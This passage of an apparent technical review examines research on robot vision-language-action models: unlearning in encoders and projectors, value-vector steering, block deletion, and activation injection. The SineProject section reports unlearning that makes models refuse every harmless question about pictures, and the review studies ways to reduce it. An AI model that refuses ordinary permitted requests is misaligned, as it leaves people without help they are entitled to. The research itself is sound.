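HFRU also worked on line drawings, although the training included none, so the edit was not limited to one style of picture. Such a broad effect could be a problem in a robot, because an encoder that no longer distinguishes knives from other tools would affect every task that involves a knife, not only the unwanted behaviour of handing one over blade first. Encoder editing seems better suited to removing private content, such as a particular family's medicine cabinet.

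### Forgetting a face but keeping the facts

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*, tried to make a model forget what a person looks like but keep written facts about them. They first taught two image-text models about invented people, then changed only the encoder and the projector. Training raised the error on questions that came with the target person's picture, while a further term protected other pictures:

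L(distillation) = ‖f − t‖²

For a picture that the model should still recognise, f is the projector's output in the edited model and t is its output in the original. Keeping f close to t gives the visual components a training signal that doesn't have to pass back through the frozen language model first.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on questions with the target's picture fell from 45.8% to 29.8%, while accuracy on questions with other invented people's pictures hardly changed (45.2% to 45.0%). Accuracy on the target's pictures fell less in Qwen2-VL-7B, from 55.2% to 42.8%. Training LLaVA's visual components without the distillation term or a mask that limits which weights can change reduced accuracy on the target's pictures to 15.8%. But accuracy on the other people's pictures also fell, to 20.5%, which suggests that recognising different people depends on many of the same weights.

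The results for written facts are harder to interpret. Accuracy fell from 38.4% to 35.8% with the full method, and to 24.0% without the mask and the distillation term. It should not have changed, because the questions came without a picture and the language model was frozen. Either the test used the visual components in some way, or something in the language model had changed.

Wang and colleagues also tried to restore the forgotten faces by retraining LLaVA on 20% of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%, compared with 29.1% to 37.4% for a rival method that also changed the language model.

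### When unlearning disrupts the projector

Unlearning can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In *SineProject*, Garg, Saratchandran and Lucey (2025) traced this problem to the projector. They taught LLaVA models to refuse harmful questions about pictures. To do this, they froze the vision encoder and trained the projector along with LoRA adapters. With several existing methods, the model also refused every harmless question.

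Their explanation concerns the projector's Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. Its condition number compares the largest effect that a weight change of a given size can have with the smallest. Suppose there are two weights and two outputs, one that triggers refusal for harmful pictures and one that does so for harmless ones:

| | Effect of weight 1 | Effect of weight 2 |
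|---|---|---|
| Output for harmful pictures | 1 | 1 |
| Output for harmless pictures | 1 | 1.01 |

Raising both weights by 1 raises the outputs by 2 and 2.01. Raising the first weight by 1 and lowering the second by 1 changes the outputs by 0 and −0.01. The condition number is about 402, so the matrix is ill-conditioned. To raise the output for harmful pictures by 1 without changing the other, training would have to change the weights by 101 and −100. Small training steps mostly move both outputs together, so the model starts refusing harmless questions too. If each weight affected only its own output, the condition number would be 1, and changing the first weight by 1 would be enough.

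SineProject freezes the original weights W, trains only ΔW, and uses W + sin(ΔW) in place of W, so no weight can move more than 1 from its original value. During unlearning, the condition number of the projector's second layer rose above a million with the standard method but stayed below a thousand with SineProject. In the seven-billion-weight model, refusals of harmless questions fell from 30.3% to 25.8%, and the model still refused practically all the harmful ones.

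The projector may be only a small part of the problem, though. An earlier change to the training loss, which treats text-only examples separately from those with pictures, had already reduced refusals of harmless requests from 100% to 30.3%. Garg and colleagues also prove that most entries of SineProject's Jacobian stay within fixed limits, but this does not guarantee good conditioning, as the table above shows with entries that are all close to 1. Their case therefore depends on their measurements, which are inconsistent. They report in one place that the standard method made conditioning 3.3 times worse, and in another that it made conditioning 1,000 to 10,000 times worse. The experiment also does not show that the projector held the harmful knowledge, because the adapters in the language backbone changed at the same time.

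## What the language backbone holds, and how much of it can be taken out

The language backbone may still hold much of what it learned from text before it was trained to control a robot, so an unwanted behaviour could depend on concepts from that earlier training, such as "red" or "fast", or on links between images and movements that only robot training created. Researchers have looked for these concepts in the backbone's weights, and have deleted large parts of the backbone to see which parts the robot needs.

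### Reading a feed-forward layer as a list of words

Each transformer block in the backbone consists of an attention step and a feed-forward layer. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the feed-forward layer as a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = m₁(x)v₁ + m₂(x)v₂ + … + mₙ(x)vₙ

Here x is the activation that enters the layer. Each v is a value vector, a fixed list of numbers stored in the weights. Each m is one neuron's activation, which depends on the input and sets how much of that neuron's value vector the layer adds to the running total. OpenVLA has about 352,000 value vectors, or 11,000 per layer.

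A value vector has the same length as the final activation, which the model uses to score every entry in its vocabulary. Researchers can therefore apply the same computation to the value vector alone to see which words score highest. In a toy model with two numbers per activation, the output weights might be (1, 0) for "up", (−1, 0) for "down" and (0, 1) for "cup". The value vector (0.9, 0.1) gives these words scores of 0.9, −0.9 and 0.1. If the neuron's activation is 3, the layer adds (2.7, 0.3) to the total, which raises the score of "up" by 2.7 unless later layers change it.

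Many real value vectors are just as easy to interpret. In PaliGemma, the image-text model on which π0 is based, one vector in layer 14 favours "mouse", "keyboard" and the French "clavier". After robot training, a vector in π0's layer 15 favours "tough" and "strength", and one in the last layer favours given names such as Javier and Jorge, which are presumably of little use for controlling a robot arm.

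### What robot training changes

To see how much of this survives robot training, Häon and colleagues drew ten value vectors at random from each of the 18 layers in PaliGemma and in π0. They counted a vector as having a pattern if at least four of its top 30 words were related in meaning or spelling. Patterns were about as frequent in π0 as in PaliGemma, even though the version of π0 they used outputs only action tokens.

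Robot training also introduced action tokens into every layer, where they make up at least a few percent of the value vectors' top 100 entries. Their share is largest in the last layer. Häon and colleagues report that training rewired fewer than 25% of the feed-forward neurons to predict actions. They also infer that the model works on the movement from the earliest layers onwards, instead of interpreting the task before planning the movement. The evidence for the early layers is weaker, because the output weights are meant for the final activation, and later layers may transform what an early one adds.

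The 25% figure also covers only part of what training can change, because it counts neurons by their value vectors. A value vector shows what a neuron contributes when it is active, but other weights determine when it becomes active. After training, a neuron might still promote "slow" but now respond to a cup near the edge of the table, and the count would not include this change.

Fine-tuning on a particular robot seems to affect mainly the action tokens. Häon and colleagues compared the general model with a version fine-tuned on DROID, a large set of demonstrations from a standardised robot platform. Almost all of the most significant differences between the two models' value vectors involved action tokens. The fine-tuned model's vectors represented some action tokens strongly and others weakly, while the general model's represented them more evenly. The 200 most frequent words in DROID's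 instructions appeared only 1.2 times as often after fine-tuning as before. An operator who searches the backbone for value vectors about knives may therefore miss much of what fine-tuning taught the robot to do with a knife.

Models that steer a moving robot also keep value vectors for direction words. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, studied DualVLN, which outputs arrow symbols instead of the words "forward", "left" and "right". They found about as many value vectors for these words in DualVLN as in the image-text model it came from. When they activated the vectors for "left" and suppressed those for "right", left turns became 7.8% more frequent and right turns 3.0% less frequent. But they ran this test on only five episodes, too few to say how large the effect is.

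### Steering the arm with value vectors

The words a value vector favours do not show whether it affects the robot's movement, so Häon and colleagues tested this directly. They selected a cluster of neurons whose value vectors favour related words and fixed their activations at a constant α while the robot worked. This leaves the weights unchanged but adds (α − m)v to the layer's output for each selected neuron, where m is the neuron's original activation and v is its value vector.

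They first steered an OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long, using clusters of 10 or 20 neurons and values of α from 2 to 20. They ran each configuration ten times on each of ten tasks. On average, the arm moved 27.73% further with the "fast" cluster than with the "slow" one, and the largest difference was 148.54%. They describe the effect as consistent, but the effect sizes range from −0.091 to 1.419 standard deviations, so at least one comparison went slightly the other way. Comparing the two clusters also doesn't show whether the "fast" one sped the arm up or the "slow" one slowed it down.

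Another experiment used clusters for "up" and varied which backbone layers the neurons came from. The arm's average displacement along the y axis was 0.007 with neurons from the first half of the layers, 0.086 with neurons from the second half, and 0.098 with neurons from any layer. The last two figures are close partly because the clusters draw on some of the same layers. In the one any-layer cluster that Häon and colleagues list in full, nine of the ten neurons come from the second half. The weak result for the first half might mean that early layers have little influence on direction, or that the method is worse at finding the relevant neurons there.

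Häon and colleagues then tried steering on a physical UR5 arm, using π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as FAST tokens. For one task, they fine-tuned it on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket. The arm carried the penguin low in a third of the demonstrations, at medium height in another third and high in the rest, but the instruction was always "place penguin in basket". They then set six neurons whose vectors favour "low" to an activation of 10. Over ten attempts, this produced the lowest trajectories of any condition. Activating six random neurons made little difference, and adding "low" to the instruction had less effect than steering. But activating the neurons for "high" did not raise the arm above its usual path. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal trajectory as high.

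The speed test gave a similar result, with smaller movements for "slow" and no clear change for "fast". However, the program computed the steered movements at each step while the robot executed only the unsteered prediction. Every new image therefore came from a normal attempt, and errors from steering could not build up as they would in a closed loop.

### What steering does to the task

Häon and colleagues measured how the arm moved, but not whether it completed the task. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) reports both for the fixed-strength method, applied to OpenVLA on all four LIBERO suites. The average success rate was 71.37% without steering. At a strength of 20, it fell to 27.37% with height steering and to 1.8% with speed steering.

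Strong steering did not reliably produce the intended movement either. At a strength of 20, the arm's average height was 1 to 11 centimetres lower than normal in all four suites. Its height above a threshold, added up over the attempt, rose in two suites and fell in the other two. Failed attempts usually last longer, which can raise this total even if the arm is no higher. At a strength of 10, height steering barely changed the success rate, but it also changed the average height by no more than 1.5 centimetres in any suite.

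Babu and colleagues also built a controller that adjusts the steering strength at every step, according to how far the arm is from a target height. The success rate stayed at 71% with the controller, but the arm's average height was within half a centimetre of its average without steering. The controller seems to preserve task success mostly by steering very little.

These results support the conclusion that some value vectors influence movement. At least on the UR5, neurons chosen by meaning also had more effect than random ones. But the results don't show that an engineer can adjust the neurons associated with "up" without disturbing the rest of the policy. Häon and colleagues note that a cluster can mix behaviours such as "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck", and that a vector's effect can shift between models and tasks.

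### Choosing which blocks to remove

Steering tests the effect of making a few neurons more active than usual. In *Drop-Then-Recovery*, Sun and colleagues instead deleted whole transformer blocks and retrained the rest.

To choose the blocks, they developed a score called GateProbe. Each block i adds its output F to the activation h that it receives. GateProbe imagines a gate α on that output:

h(i) = h(i−1) + α × F(i)

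At α = 1 the block works normally, and at α = 0 it is gone. The score depends on how quickly the training loss L changes when the gate begins to close. Since h(i) changes by F(i) for each unit of α, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂α = g(i) · F(i)

where g(i) = ∂L/∂h(i) is the gradient, which shows how sensitive the loss is to each number in the block's output activation. The score is the average size of this product over a set of examples, ignoring its sign:

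score(i) = average of |g(i) · F(i)|

For example, a block that adds (2, 0) where the gradient is (0.05, 1) scores 0.1. Another that adds (0.6, 0.1) where the gradient is (0.1, 2) scores 0.06 + 0.2 = 0.26. GateProbe would remove the first block, although it changes the activation more, because that change barely affects the loss.

Computing the scores takes one forward and one backward pass per batch of examples. For π0.5 this took 25 seconds on one data-centre processor, compared with 161 seconds for removing each block in turn and measuring the loss. GateProbe is faster because it uses the slope at α = 1 to estimate the effect of removing a block (α = 0), which is accurate only if the loss changes roughly in a straight line. Because the scores ignore sign, a block whose removal would lower the loss can score as highly as one whose removal would raise it.

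The score also estimates immediate damage, so whether it predicts recovery after fine-tuning has to be tested. Sun and colleagues reduced π0.5's 18 language blocks to two. Keeping the two that GateProbe chose, the first and the sixth, gave 92.2% success after fine-tuning. Choosing blocks by how much they rotate the activation kept the last two and gave 81.9%. Keeping the first and last blocks gave 91.0%, so GateProbe's advantage over that fixed rule is small.

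When GateProbe kept nine blocks of π0.5, all of them came from the first ten. This is surprising because the effective neurons in the steering experiments were mostly in later layers. A difference between the models may explain it. OpenVLA's last layers prepare the scores for action tokens, whereas π0.5's action expert draws on the backbone at every layer and generates the movement itself, so it may depend less on the final language blocks.

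### Which components the robot can spare

To compare components, Sun and colleagues used fixed cuts instead of GateProbe. They removed either every second block of one component or all but its first and last blocks, then fine-tuned the model on LIBERO with the same settings as the full model. OpenVLA-OFT's small action network has no transformer blocks, so they narrowed its inner layers from 4,096 numbers to 2,048 or 256.

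| What remains | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 95.0% | 91.7% |
| Half the vision blocks | 83.9% | 80.8% |
| Half the language blocks | 98.3% | 93.3% |
| Half the action component | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| Two vision blocks | 80.2% | 62.4% |
| Two language blocks | 95.1% | 91.0% |
| Smallest action component tested | 89.0% | 26.2% |

Removing half of OpenVLA-OFT's language blocks takes away 44.5% of the model's weights and raises success by 3.3 points, whereas removing half of its vision blocks takes away only 3.6% of the weights and lowers success by 11 points. Two other models, GigaBrain-0 and Lingbot-VLA, also performed about as well with half their language blocks as with all of them.

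In π0.5, the action expert tolerated the loss of half its blocks as well as the backbone did, but it failed when only two blocks were left. Whether it seems essential or redundant therefore depends on how much of it an experiment removes.

The cuts to π0.5's backbone were also incomplete. Because the action expert attends to every layer, Sun and colleagues kept the weights that produce the keys and values for its attention, about a quarter of each deleted block. Fine-tuning continued to adjust these weights, which turned them into small adapters between the backbone and the expert. OpenVLA-OFT has no such expert, and its deleted language blocks were removed entirely, so its 95.1% with two blocks is better evidence of how much of a backbone can be taken out.

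The baseline may partly explain why a robot would improve after losing half its language blocks, since Kim and colleagues obtained 97.1% with the full OpenVLA-OFT. A smaller network may also be less prone to overfitting the demonstrations. *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It compares the activations of neighbouring layers and removes layers that change them little, from both the backbone and the action component. With only a tenth of the LIBERO data, the shortened model succeeded in 84.6% of attempts, against 77.7% for the full model. The method removed up to half the layers of π0 and GR00T N1.5, and the shortened models matched or exceeded the originals on physical robots.

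### Spare capacity is not a second copy

Sun and colleagues deleted blocks from general models that they had not yet trained on LIBERO, then trained the shortened models on demonstrations of all the test tasks. The results show that two language blocks are enough to learn the tasks, but not where a full network stores them. The models had no finished LIBERO policy when the blocks were deleted, so we cannot infer that the remaining blocks held a second copy of the behaviour.

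The method that removes similar layers also removes them before fine-tuning, so its results have the same limitation. Both studies start from models that have already learned a good deal about robots in general. Some of that knowledge probably survives in the remaining layers and makes the new tasks easier to learn, but the success rates do not show how much.

Sun and colleagues come closer to testing what a trained policy depends on in a comparison of compression methods. They took an OpenVLA-OFT that already succeeded in 98% of 50 attempts on LIBERO-Goal, deleted parts of its backbone and ran it without further training:

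| Removed from the trained backbone | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% |
| 4 blocks | 78% |
| 8 blocks | 18% |
| 8 attention layers only | 98% |
| 4 feed-forward layers only | 0% |

This policy depended on blocks that a retrained model does not need. When Sun and colleagues instead deleted 16 of the 32 blocks before fine-tuning, the resulting model succeeded in all 50 attempts.

The feed-forward layers, which contain the value vectors, seem especially important to the trained policy. Deleting four of them reduced success to zero, but that does not mean these four stored the tasks. Deleting a layer also gives every later layer activations unlike those it received in training, which alone might be enough to ruin the robot's movement. Removing whole blocks did less damage than removing only their feed-forward layers, which suggests that running a block's attention step without its feed-forward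 layer can itself do harm.

Even with fine-tuning, removing whole blocks can do less harm than removing only their feed-forward layers. OpenVLA-OFT reached 98.3% after losing half its language blocks, but only 65.6% when those layers were removed from half the blocks and the attention steps were kept. In π0.5 the two cuts gave nearly equal results. How well a model recovers therefore depends on both how much is left and whether the remaining parts still work together.

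For an operator who wants to remove a behaviour by changing only the language backbone, recovery on the original tasks is much less informative than a test for the behaviour itself. Suppose a robot has learned to hand over knives blade first, along with 20 harmless tasks. An engineer could delete some language blocks from the trained model, retrain it only on the harmless tasks, and then ask it for a knife. If it still hands the knife over blade first, the remaining weights probably held part of the behaviour. If it doesn't, the deletion may have removed the behaviour, or the retraining may have overwritten it. Retraining a copy with no blocks deleted on the same demonstrations would help distinguish these explanations.

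### What the easy tasks leave untested

Sun and colleagues conclude that a robot can do well on LIBERO without much understanding of language, because the benchmark's instructions are short and follow fixed templates. A policy may still need the instruction, and some fail when the prompt is empty, but telling ten familiar sentences apart is far easier than interpreting a new one. The high scores with two language blocks may therefore be due as much to LIBERO's simple instructions as to the backbone.

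To test π0.5 under harder conditions, they ran it on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the tasks in seven ways. The table shows the results for four of these changes and the average across all seven.

| What LIBERO-Plus changes | 18 language blocks | 9 blocks | 2 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's starting pose | 60.3% | 49.7% | 36.1% |
| Instruction | 70.9% | 65.8% | 61.0% |
| Camera | 85.4% | 85.4% | 72.7% |
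| Lighting | 91.5% | 89.7% | 86.8% |
| Average of all seven | 81.4% | 77.6% | 68.8% |

The largest loss came from changing the arm's starting pose, which has nothing to do with language. Sun and colleagues conclude that the language blocks also help the robot cope with physical changes. The name "language backbone" is therefore somewhat misleading, since the image and the instruction pass through the same layers.

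In one suite, deleting blocks also reduced success with changed instructions much more than the averages suggest. In LIBERO-Goal, where the tasks differ by goal, success fell from 62.9% with all the blocks to 30.7% with two. In LIBERO-Object it fell only from 83.6% to 79.4%. The deleted blocks apparently mattered much more when the robot could not infer the task from the objects in front of it.

On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, removing half the language blocks also hurt π0.5 more in unfamiliar conditions than in familiar ones. Across seven tasks, its success rate barely changed in the standard scenes (41.7% to 41.1%) but fell from 28.0% to 21.4% in randomised ones.

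Sun and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a physical arm that sorts parcels in a warehouse setting, after training it on about 600 grasps. The robot has to lift exactly one parcel at a time, but the parcels are soft and tightly packed, and each contains a medicine bottle, which leaves little surface to grip. In one layout the robot moved parcels from a wire container to a conveyor, and in the other from a box to slots at the side.

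| Condition | Attempts | 18 language blocks | 9 blocks | 2 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container to conveyor | 60 | 63.3% | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Box to side slots | 60 | 75.0% | 71.7% | 66.7% |
| Side slots, box turned | 20 | 75% | 70% | 70% |

With half the blocks, the robot did about as well as the full model in both layouts. Changed lighting widened the gap between the full model and the smallest one, which had two blocks. Under green light, the full model succeeded in 50% of 20 attempts and the two-block model in 35%. When the researchers took the box away, the figures were 60% and 40%. These gaps are only three and four parcels, so they are weak evidence on their own, but they agree with the losses on LIBERO-Plus and RoboTwin. An engineer who edits the backbone and then checks only the standard LIBERO tasks could easily miss this kind of damage.

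## How choosing the goal and producing the movement are divided between backbone and action expert

Deleting blocks shows how much of a backbone a robot can do without, but not what the backbone contributes to a particular movement. In a model with an action expert, the backbone might decide which object to move while the expert works out how to move it. Grant and colleagues tested this idea in π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, and compared them with two models that they treat as having no separate expert, OpenVLA-OFT and the 0.9-billion-weight X-VLA, which is designed for several types of robot.

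After more than 420,000 attempts, nearly all in simulation, researchers concluded that the backbone selects the goal and the action expert produces movements towards fixed positions in the workspace, even if the objects are no longer there. Their evidence that the backbone selects the goal is stronger than their evidence that the movements are towards fixed positions.

### Replaying one task in another task's scene

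In their main experiment, cross-task injection, Grant and colleagues injected activations from task A while the robot faced the scene for task B. In π0.5, they replaced the output of the expert's last two layers in all 50 slots at every time step.

To measure the effect, they compared the resulting movements with normal runs of both tasks. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two movements in the same direction, 0 for movements at right angles and −1 for opposite ones:

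Δ = cos(injected run, task A) − cos(injected run, task B)

A positive Δ means that the arm moved more as it does in task A. The override rate is the share of comparisons that favour task A, leaving out near-ties:

override rate = P(Δ > 0.05, given that |Δ| > 0.05)

If the similarity is 0.80 to task A and 0.30 to task B, Δ is 0.50 and the comparison counts as an override. If the similarities are 0.62 and 0.60, Δ is only 0.02, which is within the tie band, so the comparison is excluded. Excluding ties can greatly change the override rate. If 40 of 100 comparisons favour task A and the other 60 are ties, the rate is 100%. Grant and colleagues therefore also report a rate that includes ties.

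| Model | Attempts | Task B completed | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

For X-VLA and GR00T, the last column uses the gripper's velocity instead of the commanded movement. Measured by commanded movement, X-VLA's rate with ties is 39.5%, because 60% of those comparisons are ties. GR00T's fall from 57.0% to 6.7% must have another cause, since only 5.6% of its gripper comparisons are ties. The lower figure comes from a smaller set of 180 attempts, but the change of measure probably explains most of the difference. Whether the injection redirected GR00T in most cases or very few therefore depends on the measure used.

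SmolVLA's 52.1% override rate is the average of two experiments. Injecting into its action expert gave 78.6%, and injecting into its backbone gave 25.6%. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to its alternating expert layers, but their intervention was also weaker than in π0.5. In π0.5 they replaced the whole residual stream at a layer, whereas in SmolVLA they replaced only each layer's feed-forward output, so the rest of the residual stream still came from the current scene.

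### How much the replay can show

The 99.6% for π0.5 seems to follow largely from the method. The injection completely overwrites the output of the expert's last layer. After that, the model only converts the activations into a velocity, so the camera image can no longer influence the velocity. Grant and colleagues describe this themselves when they explain why the starting noise matters:

final movement = recorded movement + (new noise − recorded noise)

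If the recorded run started from noise of 0.5 and ended at a movement of 0.2, the injected velocities add up to −0.3. A new run that starts from 0.1 would therefore end at −0.2 instead of 0.2. When the researchers reused the recorded noise in simulation, the output matched the recorded movement exactly. They also reused the noise on the physical arm, but not in the main simulation experiments.

The physical arm was a UR10e, controlled by a π0.5 model fine-tuned on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. The arm succeeded in 44 of 52 replays, stacking blocks in all 26 attempts and putting a soft toy in a bowl in 18 of 26. In the other eight, it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it.

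The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In 50 of 50 attempts, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper there, even if nothing was there. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. Without injection, the same policy reached for the object in its new position. This shows that the policy can respond to where objects are, and that the injected activations specify a place.

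Random vectors of the same size gave an override rate of 45.5% over 200 attempts, close to the 50% expected by chance, so the content of the recording matters. But the override rate is a loose measure of whether the arm repeats task A. In one test, playing the recorded steps in random order still gave 87.0%, although a shuffled grasp is unlikely to work. By a stricter measure, which compares the shape of the whole path, the movement was closer to task A in 90.7% of attempts on LIBERO-Goal and 86.4% on LIBERO-Spatial. On LIBERO-Long, the figure was only 45.8% of 24 attempts, perhaps because injection often cut those attempts short.

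Partial injection is more informative because it preserves some information from the current scene. Grant and colleagues mixed recorded and current activations in different proportions, with 35 attempts at each. When recorded activations made up a quarter of the mixture, the arm followed task A in 4 attempts and completed task B in 19. When they made up half, it followed task A in 34. The current image evidently did not correct the movement at that proportion, though the 35 attempts cover only seven pairs of tasks.

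### Memorised movements in ordinary policies

Tests without injection give better evidence of whether a policy has memorised positions. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the standard tasks in ways that should not matter to a robot that understands them. In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they removed the bottle, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped at nothing. When they put a can of soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. It made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

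These are individual examples, but success rates also fell sharply when objects moved. Success dropped to zero for OpenVLA and π0 once objects were displaced by more than 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. Zhou and colleagues report that the gripper moved towards the old position even after small shifts. This is more specific evidence of memorisation than a low success rate, since a robot can also fail because the scene is unfamiliar.

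*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that Sun and colleagues used to test their shortened models, varies seven aspects of the tasks. The table gives success rates for five of them.

| What changes | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Camera | 1.1% | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Instruction wording | 26.8% | 81.5% | 61.0% |
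| Object layout | 31.6% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Background | 25.3% | 92.4% | 78.5% |

The layout changes include both adding distracting objects and moving the target. For five of the ten models tested, including π0, the added objects reduced success only slightly, while moving the target reduced it significantly. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models have learned where the target usually is instead of what it is. The results for the starting pose are consistent with this, because a memorised series of displacements ends in the wrong place if the arm starts somewhere else.

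But the policies use camera images rather than simply replaying movements. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera and left the wrist camera working, three models still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of attempts. With both cameras blacked out, success was close to zero. *VLA-Trace* (2026) also found that fine-tuning moved attention in π0.5 and OpenVLA from the background towards the places where the robot meets the object, and that this attention followed the relevant objects over time. Attention alone does not show that a model uses an object's exact position, but this pattern is hard to reconcile with a policy that only repeats coordinates.

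Newer results suggest that better training can remove much of this weakness. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that a robot model of a different type scored 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points more than π0.5, and succeeded in 96.2% of attempts with changed starting poses. The model was fine-tuned on the benchmark's official demonstrations, so the score does not measure how well it would handle kinds of change it was not trained on.

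If a robot picks up the red cup instead of the blue one, an operator can swap the cups to test whether the robot memorised a position, without inspecting the model's internals.

### Evidence that the backbone supplies the goal

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* that the action expert in π0.5 and GR00T receives the image and the instruction only through the backbone. The backbone must therefore pass on information about the goal, but how much it works out first is an open question.

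Grant and colleagues injected activations from another task separately into SmolVLA's action expert and its backbone. Injecting them into the expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while injecting them into the backbone usually made the arm stall until time ran out. They suggest that, in models with separate components, an arm that moves decisively to the wrong place points to a fault in the expert, and an arm that doesn't settle on any movement points to a fault in the backbone.

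This rule could mislead an operator. If the backbone selects the goal, a fault there could also make the arm go to the red cup without stalling. Even in SmolVLA, the backbone injections had an override rate of 25.6%, so some of them did not stall the arm.

Probes provide some further support, but from different models. In SmolVLA, a probe recovered 58% of the measurable information about the physical state from the expert and 13% from the backbone. In π0.5, probes identified the task from the backbone with up to 76.4% accuracy. In the last layer, accuracy was 68.9% from the backbone and 62.6% from the expert, but in the first layer the expert was ahead, at 64.0% to 56.4%.

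The most direct evidence comes from editing the backbone's activations. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then tried to restore the goal in one of three ways:

- A patch overwrites the activations at the instruction's positions with their average under the true instruction.
- A per-position gap adds the average difference between the true instruction and the filler, separately at each position.
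- A single direction averages those differences over the positions and adds the same vector everywhere.

The table gives the best result for each model.

| Edit to the backbone | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with filler | 12/150 | 0/50 | 2/90 | 3/100 | 6/30 |
| None, with the true instruction | 139/150 | 46/50 | 86/90 | 91/100 | 30/30 |
| Best edit, with filler | 137/150 | 44/50 | 50/90 | 93/100 | 8/30 |
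| Random edit of the same size | 6/150 | 0/150 | 3/90 | 10/100 | 6/30 |
| Edit for another task | 2/150 | 1/150 | 0/90 | 0/100 | 0/30 |

The edits restored the goal in four of the five models. The patch is the least surprising success, since it more or less gives the instruction back to the model. The π0.5 result is more informative, because adding a single vector at layer 2 of the backbone was enough for 113 successes in 150 attempts. The same method failed completely in SmolVLA, where the signal varies by position. In X-VLA, the edit also had to cover the image positions, because the encoder spreads the instruction across them.

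An earlier trial on π0.5 found no effect at layers 9 and 13, so the model apparently reads the instruction in its early layers. All these edits restored goals that the policy could already carry out in the same scene. Grant and colleagues did not test whether an edit can override a competing instruction, which is closer to what an operator would need to block an unwanted request. Such an edit would still leave the movement itself in the model.

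The results do not show whether the activations the backbone passes to the action expert specify an object or a place. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes a test that could distinguish the two. Suppose an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction asks for the apple. The test patches in activations from a run with the same instruction but with the fruits swapped. The arm will reach to the right and take the banana if the activations specify a place, but will still take the apple if they specify an object.

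### Running the robot without an instruction

If the instruction determines the goal, a robot given no instruction should fail whenever the scene allows more than one task. Grant and colleagues tested this with an empty prompt. Each cell below shows success with the correct instruction, then with the empty prompt.

| Suite | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 91.0% → 31.6% | 100% → 96.0% | 100% → 60.0% | 93.0% → 70.0% |
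| LIBERO-Spatial | 91.0% → 55.0% | 92.0% → 58.0% | 98.0% → 48.0% | not tested |
| LIBERO-Goal | 92.6% → 5.8% | 98.0% → 12.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% | 97.0% → 0.0% |
| LIBERO-Long | 86.4% → 56.6% | not tested | 87.6% → 28.0% | 83.0% → 67.0% |

All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks take place in the same scene, so a robot that picked one at random would be right about 10% of the time. The models succeeded at about that rate or lower. In the other suites, the scene shows more about the task, and success fell less. Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies use the instruction mainly when the image does not identify the goal.

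SmolVLA is an exception. On LIBERO-Object, it succeeded in 89.2% of attempts with the correct instruction and in none of 500 with an empty prompt. But a version trained for another benchmark, MetaWorld, succeeded in 82.0% of attempts on easy tasks without an instruction, compared with 85.0% with one. An empty prompt is also an unusual input, so some failures may come from that rather than from missing information about the goal.

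Fei and colleagues, however, found that blanking OpenVLA-OFT's instruction significantly reduced success only on LIBERO-Long. A policy probably could not keep a high success rate on LIBERO-Goal without knowing which of ten tasks to do, so the 12.0% that Grant and colleagues measured seems more plausible. Both groups found that the model hardly needs the instruction on LIBERO-Object. When Fei and colleagues changed the target to another object in the same scene, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero and the robot often carried out the original task.

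Other prompts had less consistent effects on π0.5. When Grant and colleagues gave it the full instruction for a different LIBERO-Goal task, success at the original task fell from 91.5% to zero, so the policy responded to the new instruction. But when they changed only the object's name, the gripper's final position did not differ significantly between names. With only 60 attempts in one of the three suites, that test could have missed a real difference.

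The probes could read the instruction with over 99% accuracy even when it made little difference to the movement. Grant and colleagues take this as evidence against Huang and colleagues' explanation for lock-in, that the vision encoder drifts during fine-tuning. They argue that the model still understands the instruction and that the fault lies later, in the action pathway. However, their probes distinguished kinds of prompt, such as an empty one from a negated one. A model could keep that information and still fail to connect the word "blue" with the right cup, so the probes do not rule out drift in the encoder.

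### Where the instruction affects the action expert

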